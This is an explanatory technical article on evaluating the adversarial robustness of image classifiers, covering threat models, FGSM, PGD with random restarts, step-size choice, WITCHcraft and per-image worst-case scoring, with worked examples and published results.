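# Evaluating adversarial robustness with an ensemble of white-box attacks: PGD with random restarts, the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, MIM and AutoAttack

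## What a white-box robustness evaluation measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. The alteration can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a standard photo classifier mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

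A robustness evaluation measures how well a classifier holds up against such alterations. The evaluator searches around each test image for an alteration that produces a wrong label, and counts the model as robust on the images where the search finds none. The search is "white-box" if it may use everything about the model, including its weights and the gradients computed from them. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a widely used set of guidelines, bases it on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the converse does not hold.

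### The threat model and the norms

Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. White-box evaluations of image classifiers usually count any wrong label as a success and assume the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Only the attacker's capabilities then vary, so "threat model" often means the set of altered images the attacker may submit. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this definition. For an image x with correct label y, the set contains every image z whose pixel values are between 0 and 1 and whose distance from x is at most ε. An adversarial example is any z in that set that the classifier does not label y.

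The distance is usually one of two norms of the perturbation δ = z − x:

- L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

Most results in this field are reported on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual budget is ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in the L∞ norm, which lets the attacker raise or lower each value independently by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

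An L2 limit allows a different set of perturbations than an L∞ limit. Croce and Hein use an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which would let an attacker change a single colour value by half its range. An L∞ limit of 8/255 forbids that change but allows all 3,072 values to shift by 8/255, a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. Neither set contains the other, so a score under one norm does not carry over to the other.

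Nobody claims that these norms capture what people see. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. A good score therefore supports a narrower conclusion than a bad one, because it doesn't show that the model would withstand those attacks.

A score also means little without its ε. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks not trained for robustness. One of them, an undefended network, labelled 95.8% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 0% at ε = 0.031, 12.2% at 0.0025 and 89.9% at 0.0005.

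A white-box robustness evaluation measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks. Images that the model gets wrong without any attack also count against it, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on unaltered images (the "clean" accuracy). For example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Croce and Hein measured a clean accuracy of 87.14% for this network and a robust accuracy of 44.04% at ε = 8/255.

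### The loss that the attacker maximises

A classifier network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class y:

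CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. If a perturbation changes the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the probability of the correct class falls to 0.42, the loss rises to 0.87, and the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

The attacker wants to maximise the error count, which for a single image is either 0 or 1. The count stays at 0 until the perturbation moves the image across a boundary between classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives her no direction to move in. She therefore maximises a smooth surrogate loss that tends to rise as the image approaches the boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic white-box attack, takes repeated gradient steps on this loss and projects the image back into the allowed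 set after each step.

Cross-entropy tends to rise when the model makes an error, but not always. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which a higher loss leads away from an error. With ten classes, suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 at point A, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the loss is −log 0.11, or 2.21. At point B, the correct class has 0.49 and one rival 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, yet the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will choose A over B and miss the adversarial example.

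The case is artificial, but the ambiguity covers a wide range of loss values. With ten classes, an input whose cross-entropy is between 0.69 (log 2) and 2.30 (log 10) can be classified correctly or incorrectly. The gradient of the cross-entropy can also round to zero when the model is very confident. An evaluator can therefore choose the wrong loss for the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

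### Why a failed attack proves nothing

If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered image and seeing the wrong label. If the attack finds none, either no adversarial example exists within ε or the attack missed one. In *New CleverHans Feature*, a short report on a software library for attacks, Goodfellow (2018) starts from this asymmetry to explain how results should be counted.

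Exhaustive search cannot settle the question. Even if the attacker changes each value only by whole steps on the 0-to-255 scale, a limit of 8 steps in either direction allows 17 options for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images around one photograph. Random sampling does not help either when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

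Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack gives an upper bound on robustness, because the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured one but never higher, while a proof gives a lower bound. They add that the upper bound may be useless if the attacks are weak, and their own paper provides an example. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another network, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then found adversarial examples for every image. The earlier measurement was an accurate record of what weak attacks had achieved, but it was almost no evidence of how robust the defence was. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that stronger attacks later broke almost all of the published defences in this line of work.

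A certificate is a proof that an image is robust, so it has to cover every picture in the allowed set. One way to obtain it is to compute the smallest lead that the correct class's logit has over any other logit anywhere in the set. If that minimum is above zero, no adversarial example exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Many verifiers therefore use an overestimate of what the attacker can do. Interval bound propagation, for example, replaces each pixel value with the interval from that value minus ε to that value plus ε, and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. The result is a box that contains every output the attacker could reach, along with many that are unreachable. If the correct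 class wins everywhere in the box, the image is certified. If it does not, the image may still be robust, so certification can underestimate robustness, whereas attacks can overestimate it.

The true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy, and sometimes the gap is small. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. A network trained with SABR, a method that aims at certifiability, kept 35.7% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 35.3%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff is lower clean accuracy, 52.0% compared with 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

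Networks of the latter kind are generally hard to verify, as Melis and colleagues point out, so evaluators usually have only the upper bound on robust accuracy. That bound falls as attacks improve. Croce and Hein list 47.04% as the previously reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, and their own attacks lowered the figure for the same network by three points.

### Counting the worst case for each image

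Any single attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so evaluators run several. The better way to combine their results is the per-example worst case, which counts an image as robust only if every restart of every attack fails on it. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate robustness, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

Take ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack, and three attacks A, B and C.

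| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | fails | fails | fails | yes |
| 4 | fails | fails | succeeds | no |
| 5 | fails | succeeds | fails | no |
| 6 | succeeds | fails | fails | no |
| 7 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | no |
| 8, 9, 10 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| **Images left standing** | **5** | **5** | **6** | **3** |

Individually, the attacks give robust accuracies of 50%, 50% and 60%. The model classifies only three of the ten images correctly under all three attacks, so the combined score is 30%. Attack C is the weakest individually, but leaving it out would raise the combined score to 40%, because it is the only attack that fools the model on image 4.

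Goodfellow uses the term "attack bundling" for counting an image as an error if any of the attacks fools the model on it. He gives an example of how much the resulting error rate can differ from that of the best single attack. Suppose there are 100 attacks and 100 images, and each attack fools the model on only one image, which is different for every attack. The best single attack produces an error rate of 1%, while the combined error rate is 100%.

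The gap between the strongest single attack and the combination is often much smaller in practice. In Croce and Hein's tests of Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy was 44.28% under the strongest single attack and 44.04% under the combination, a difference of 24 images in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues still recommend the per-example figure, although they also observe that the strongest single attack usually comes close to it. Calculating the per-example figure requires no further attack runs, and adding an attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

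The rule assumes an attacker who can try many perturbations on an image and submit the best one. In the white-box setting, she can do this on her own copy of the model. Goodfellow notes that defences with random components complicate this, because a perturbation that worked on the first try may not work on the second. For these defences, he suggests choosing the perturbation that does best on average over repeated runs.

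### Four ways to vary the attack

Combining attacks helps only to the extent that they fail on different images, so the differences between them matter. Four methods are common, and each changes a different part of the basic PGD attack.

- PGD with random restarts changes the starting point, by running the same attack several times from new random places in the allowed set.
- The Carlini-Wagner margin loss changes the loss, from the cross-entropy to the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.
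- MIM, the momentum iterative method, changes the update direction, by letting gradients from earlier steps influence the current one.
- AutoAttack changes the mix of attacks, by combining two automated versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, FAB and Square Attack.

AutoAttack, usually listed among the white-box attacks, includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack changes the image at random and uses only the scores that the model returns. A white-box attacker can use it because she can do everything that a less informed attacker can, and it helps her when a model has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. Square Attack can still succeed on such a model because it does not depend on the gradients. Carlini and colleagues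 consider it strong evidence of masking when a gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based ones, which have more information and should normally do better.

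## Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD developed in three stages between 2014 and 2017. The first attack took a single gradient step, the second took many small steps, and PGD added a random starting point.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel value by the full ε at once:

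x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1.

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near the image. If g is the gradient and δ a small perturbation, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

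The attacker wants to maximize the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ limit, she can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε without affecting the others. Her best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The size of gᵢ affects only how much she gains from changing that pixel value. The total gain is ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the loss.

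Under an L2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. The best step is then proportional to the gradient: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. For a gradient of (2, −1, 2), which has length 3, an L∞ step of size α is (α, −α, α), while an L2 step of the same size is (2α/3, −α/3, 2α/3). Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give the general rule that the best step is the perturbation in the allowed set with the largest inner product with the gradient.

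FGSM is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The linear approximation was also good enough to fool ordinary neural networks, one of which misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits at the same ε.

FGSM is not good enough for evaluating defences. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network classified 90.3% of clean images correctly, 95.1% of images attacked with FGSM, and 0.0% of images attacked with PGD. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, and calls it "label leaking". The paper attributes this to the simple, predictable pattern produced by a single step computed from the true label,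 which the network can learn to recognise. The effect vanishes with iterative attacks, and the paper advises against using FGSM to evaluate robustness.

### Many steps: the basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α, starting from the original image:

x⁰ = x,  xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

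The attack computes a new gradient after every step, so the direction can change as the loss surface curves. "Clip" returns any value that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value. For an original pixel value X and a new value X′ on the 0-to-255 scale, the rule is

Clip(X′) = min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8, this gives 10 steps, two more than a pixel value needs to get from the original image to the edge of the ball.

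"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM with the basic iterative method on a standard ImageNet classifier, with ε measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε. Increasing ε reduced accuracy little further until about 32, and at high values the added noise destroyed the content of the image. The iterative method made finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often than FGSM for any ε below 48.

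### PGD and its two projections

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues set it out, uses the same update but starts from a random point in the allowed set:

x⁰ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because gradient ascent on the loss is the same as gradient descent on its negative.

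An allowed image must lie in both the ε-ball and the valid pixel range, so PGD projects it first onto the ε-ball and then onto the pixel range. Without the second projection, the attack could produce a pixel value of 258, which an ordinary image file can't store, and the evaluator could count an image outside the threat model as a success.

Under an L∞ limit, both projections clip each value separately, and their order does not matter. Under an L2 limit, the first projection multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε. Clipping to the valid range afterwards cannot push the image out of the ball, because the original values already lie in that range and clipping can only move a value closer to its original.

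Two iterations on three pixel values show both kinds of clipping. The original values are 120, 3 and 250, with ε = 8 and a step size of 2. Suppose the random start adds 7, −1 and 4, and the gradient signs are (+, −, +) in the first iteration and (−, −, +) in the second.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 3 | 250 |
| Range allowed by ε | 112 to 128 | −5 to 11 | 242 to 258 |
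| Range allowed by both limits | 112 to 128 | 0 to 11 | 242 to 255 |
| Random start | 127 | 2 | 254 |
| Iteration 1: after the step | 129 | 0 | 256 |
| Iteration 1: after clipping | 128 | 0 | 255 |
| Iteration 2: after the step | 126 | −2 | 257 |
| Iteration 2: after clipping | 126 | 0 | 255 |
| Total change | +6 | −3 | +5 |

In the first iteration, projection clips the first value from 129 to 128, the ε limit, and the third from 256 to 255, the top of the pixel range. The gradient sign for the first value then flips, so that value moves away from the limit. The second value reaches 0 and stays there because the next step would make it negative. It started at 3, so it cannot fall by the full 8.

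### Whether the sign is necessary

The argument for using the sign of the gradient applies to a single step on a linear loss. PGD takes many steps on a curved loss, where discarding the gradient's size isn't obviously harmless. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) wrote that the success of signed gradients had puzzled researchers since its discovery.

One practical advantage of a signed step is that it moves every value by exactly α, whatever the scale of the gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared signed and raw gradients, tuning the step size for each. The search covered step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for signed gradients, and multipliers from 1 to at least 30,000 for raw gradients, which are tiny.

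The signed version was also somewhat stronger when Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The raw-gradient attack was stronger for the first three steps, but after seven steps the network's accuracy was 43.19% under the signed attack and 44.54% under the raw one. By then, the signed attack had pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of the ε-ball, compared with 59.1% for the raw gradient, which left many values close to where they had started.

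Yang and colleagues partly blame clipping. A raw step can carry a value far past the limit, and when the projection cuts off the excess, it also discards the information that this value had a large gradient. They therefore let a hidden copy of the perturbation grow without limit and clipped it only to compute gradients and to produce the final image. This version reduced accuracy to 42.88%, slightly lower than the signed attack did, with only 70.6% of the values at the limit.

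So the sign is a good default for L∞ attacks, but it isn't necessary. How much it helps varies between networks. On another CIFAR-10 test, at ε = 16/255, the signed attack was almost five points stronger than the raw one, while on a few CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks the raw gradient was slightly stronger.

### The step size

A signed step of size α changes a pixel value by at most α, so n steps change it by at most n·α. A value has to move ε to reach the edge of the ball from the original image, but it may have to move up to 2ε from a random start if it starts at the opposite face. The usual settings differ in how far they let a value move.

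| Setting | ε | Step size | Steps | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, at ε = 8 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 evaluation | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, 100-step rule | any | 2.5ε/100 | 100 | 2.5ε |

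Of these, only the 100-step rule derives the step size from ε and the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues chose it so that the attack can reach the ball's boundary from any point in the ball and still have steps left to move along the boundary.

If the step is too small, the attack runs out of iterations. With ε = 8, twenty steps of 0.1 move a value by at most 2. If the starting point changes a value by −7, the attack can only bring that change to −5, even if the loss is highest at +8.

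If the step is too large, the attack overshoots. From anywhere in the ball, a step of 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one face or the other. Suppose ε is 8 and the loss is highest at a change of +5. With a step of 16, the value jumps between +8 and −8. With a step of 2, it gets much closer to +5 but can still end up alternating between +4 and +6. A fixed step is therefore a compromise between crossing the ball quickly and settling on a maximum.

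Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even for convex problems, which are much easier than attacking a neural network. When they ran PGD with momentum (an average over past steps) for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, the loss levelled off below the best achievable value every time. In a comparison of three step sizes on 43 networks, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' step of 2 at ε = 8 is also ε/4. However, 2ε worked best on some networks with gradient masking, so an evaluator who always uses ε/4 would overestimate the robustness of those networks, which most need careful testing. Croce and Hein's own attack, Auto-PGD, automatically reduces the step size when progress stalls.

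### WITCHcraft: randomising the step

Chiang and colleagues had found signs of this problem earlier. Their attack, WITCHcraft, changes one line of PGD so that each iteration draws a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2a. The average step is still a, but the pixel values no longer all move by the same amount, which makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a cycle.

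They tested it on networks that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The table gives the robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | MNIST, 100 steps | MNIST, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step | 47.04% | 45.29% | 92.52% | 91.91% |
| WITCHcraft | 45.92% | 45.20% | 91.68% | 91.00% |

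On MNIST, 100 steps of WITCHcraft reduced accuracy more than 500 steps of ordinary PGD, so the extra iterations did not make up for PGD's fixed step size. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker. WITCHcraft's advantage fell from 1.12 percentage points at 20 steps to 0.09 at 100, or about nine images in 10,000. Some of the advantage may also come from an untuned baseline, since Chiang and colleagues found that tuning PGD's fixed step size made it a stronger attack on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, WITCHcraft beat even the best tuned PGD result in a 40-step comparison, at every average step size they tried.

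### The min-max formula and the first-order conjecture

These gains of a point or so matter because Mądry and colleagues had made a strong claim for PGD. They described robust training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Adversarial training alternates between the two by perturbing a batch of images and then updating the weights on them.

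If the true inner maximum of the loss for an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image. But PGD may not find that maximum, so withstanding PGD guarantees robustness only if PGD comes close to it.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured, without proof, that no attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better maxima than PGD. They called such attackers "first-order" adversaries and described PGD as a "universal" one. Their main evidence was that PGD runs from many random starting points reached very similar loss values. They also found that networks trained against PGD resisted other attacks. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, the lowest of any attack they tried.

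They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but thought first-order methods would have trouble finding them. WITCHcraft is also a first-order method, and it beat PGD with the standard settings. Its gains are probably too small to refute a conjecture about "significantly" better maxima, but they show that PGD with a fixed step was not the best first-order attack available.

Mądry and colleagues report a larger failure in the 2019 revision of their paper. They attacked their MNIST network, which they had trained for L∞ robustness, with L2 perturbations. PGD found no adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a limit large enough that the perturbations could change which digit a person would see. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was far more fragile. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixel values,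 and that this masked the gradients PGD needs. The result doesn't contradict their conjecture, which covers only attackers who use gradients.

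## Random restarts and the number of iterations

An evaluator who runs PGD chooses the number of iterations, which limits how far each run can increase the loss, and the number of restarts, which is how many times the attack starts from a new random point. In papers, the first run usually counts as a restart, so "20 restarts" means 20 runs in total. The number of gradient computations per image is the number of runs times the number of iterations, so 20 runs of 100 iterations need 2,000. These gradient computations take up most of the attack's compute.

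### Why neither budget replaces the other

Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with two values of each budget. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **40 steps** | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| **100 steps** | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with one run and by 1.1 points with 20 runs. Going from one run to 20 lowers it by 2.8 points at 40 steps and by 2.5 points at 100. Each increase keeps most of its effect when the other has already been made, which suggests that extra steps and extra runs mostly succeed on different images.

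Extra steps help partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can't move a pixel value all the way across the ball.

Restarts can't make up for missing steps in general, because a random start adds almost nothing to the loss. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image affects the loss equally, pushing every value to its better extreme raises the loss by 3,072 equal units. At a random point in the ball, the contributions vary in sign and size and mostly cancel. Their typical total is √(3,072/3), or 32 units, about 1% of what the attacker gets by following the gradient.

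Extra steps can't make up for missing restarts either, because a run that has settled on a local maximum tends to stay there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, provide figures that allow a comparison at equal cost. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, which served as a baseline for their own defence. Its accuracy was 47.2% after 7 steps, 45.6% after 20, 45.1% after 100 and 45.0% after 1,000, so the last 900 steps lowered it by only 0.1 points. Ten runs of 100 steps also need 1,000 gradient computations, and they lowered accuracy to 43.4%. (The restart results don't specify which of two network sizes Yang and colleagues used. The larger one had an accuracy of 46.8% after 1,000 steps, so for that network the gain from restarts would be even greater.)

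### Mądry and colleagues' landscape experiment

The main evidence for PGD as a "universal" first-order attack came from restarts. Mądry and colleagues used them to check whether different starting points lead to very different losses. If they did, an attacker could never be confident of having come near the worst case.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss over 100 iterations for 20 PGD runs on the same image, each starting from a uniformly random point in the L∞ ball around it. The plots cover MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in a fairly consistent way and levelled off after a small number of iterations. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

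They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses again formed a narrow distribution, with no extreme outliers.

The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, two random points are typically about 1.42 apart in L2 distance, compared with 3.48 between opposite corners of the ball. Between two maxima, the loss dipped by a constant factor before rising again, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. A run that only increases the loss can't cross such a dip, so more steps won't take it from one maximum to another.

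Mądry and colleagues concluded that the attacker's problem is tractable. The ball contains many separate maxima, but they are about equally high, so it hardly matters which one PGD finds.

### Why clustered losses don't make restarts useless

The evidence is strong for the ten images in the larger experiment, because if none of 100,000 runs reaches an unusually high loss, a single run probably has less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching one. But an evaluation covers thousands of images, and restarts matter only on those where some runs succeed and others fail.

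Such images can be uncommon and still affect the score. Increasing the number of runs from one to 20, at 100 steps each, lowered the MNIST network's score by 2.5 points, or about 250 of 10,000 test images. If 2.5% of images depend on restarts, a random sample of five has an 88% chance of including none of them.

A narrow range of losses can also include both successes and failures. Suppose only two classes have any real probability. The prediction then changes when the loss passes log 2, or 0.693. If 100 runs end with losses spread between 0.68 and 0.70, some have fooled the model and others haven't.

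The example that Mądry and colleagues plotted for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is far from that point. Its loss stays around 0.2 to 0.3, so the correct class keeps a probability of about 0.74 or more. Every run fails on this image by a wide margin, and restarts could not have changed the result. The experiment supports the claim that PGD finds typical maxima reliably, but it doesn't measure how many images near the boundary one run will miss.

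### The arithmetic of restarts

Let p be the probability that one run, from a random start, finds an adversarial example for a given image. A run fails with probability 1 − p, and R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^R. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(success in R runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^R

For a hard image with p = 0.02, the probability grows as follows:

| Runs | Probability of at least one success |
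|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

An evaluator who uses one run will almost always count this image as robust, while one who uses 100 will usually find that it isn't. It takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of finding an adversarial example.

The formula applies to one image, and p varies between images. The expected robust accuracy after R runs is the average of (1 − p)^R over all test images, with p = 1 for images that the model already misclassifies. The first few runs break the images with a high p. The remaining images have a lower p, so each further run breaks fewer of them.

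A hypothetical test set has 1,000 images. For 400 of them p is 1, and for 480 it is 0. The other 120 consist of 40 images each with p = 0.5, p = 0.02 and p = 0.001.

| Runs | Expected robust accuracy | Images broken per additional run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | – |
| 10 | 55.2% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 49.5% | 0.03 |

Each tenfold increase in runs lowers measured accuracy by roughly three points, so the reduction per run falls by a factor of about ten from each row to the next. After 1,000 runs, the evaluator's estimate is still 1.5 points above the true value of 48%.

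The measurements on Yang and colleagues' baseline follow a similar pattern. With 100 steps per run, accuracy was 43.4% after 10 runs, 42.7% after 20 and 41.7% after 50. The decline per run slowed by about half, from 0.07 points to 0.03, but the decline per doubling of the number of runs stayed at 0.7 to 0.8 points, so more than 50 runs would probably lower accuracy further.

In adversarial training, unlike in evaluation, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start every time it reappears.

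### What restarts and extra steps have changed in practice

Restarts matter most when a defence makes the loss hard to maximise with gradient steps. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied one such defence, logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to two paired images. They found that the variants using only unaltered images made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without making the networks robust. PGD with many restarts and a well-chosen step size still found these examples. A variant that pairs each image with its adversarial version retained some robustness, but less than its inventors had claimed.

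Those less compute-intensive variants had lowered p in the formula, but not to zero. A standard evaluation with one run could not distinguish this from robustness.

Mosbach also tested a defence for Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), as reported in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They had adversarially trained a network on small versions of ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack, but fell to 52.9% when Mosbach used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

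The last figure comes from only 1,000 test images. A measured share of 52.9% has a standard error of

√(0.529 × 0.471 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 49.8% to 56.0%, which excludes 57.2%. The gap of 4.3 points is 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for all of it, but the true effect of the restarts could be anywhere from about one point to seven.

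Hendrycks and colleagues don't report a single-run score on the same 1,000 images, which would have given a much more precise comparison. The difference would then depend only on images where the first run failed and a later restart succeeded. If there were 43 of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points.

The subset also affects their comparison with earlier work. They note that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the 45.8% of an ordinary adversarially trained network. Sampling error is too small to explain that lead. The comparison also favours the older network, because it was attacked with only 20 steps and no restarts. Its score would probably have fallen under the stronger attack too. But the restarts did reduce the reported lead from 11.6 points to 7.1.

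According to Hendrycks and colleagues, evaluators at the time normally used many steps but few restarts. With those settings, they would have found almost no adversarial examples on this network.

Extra steps matter more on some other networks. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet classifiers at ε = 16/255. Their own design, S3TA-16, looks at different parts of an image over 16 rounds before choosing a label. They compared it with ResNet-152, a standard network, and DENOISE, an earlier defence. Each attack pushed the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of images that each network still labelled correctly.

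| Network (steps per attack during training) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 250 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (10) | 53.5% | 36.9% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-152 (30) | 53.3% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| S3TA-16 (10) | 57.5% | 44.2% | 40.7% | 38.7% |
| DENOISE (30) | 56.3% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| S3TA-16 (30) | 55.1% | 47.2% | 46.7% | 46.1% |

A 10-step evaluation ranks the last three networks in exactly the wrong order. The version of S3TA-16 trained on 10-step attacks comes first at 10 steps and last of the three at 100. The two ResNets are almost tied at 10 steps but differ by 6.7 points at 1,000. Using too few steps can therefore change the ranking of models as well as inflate their scores.

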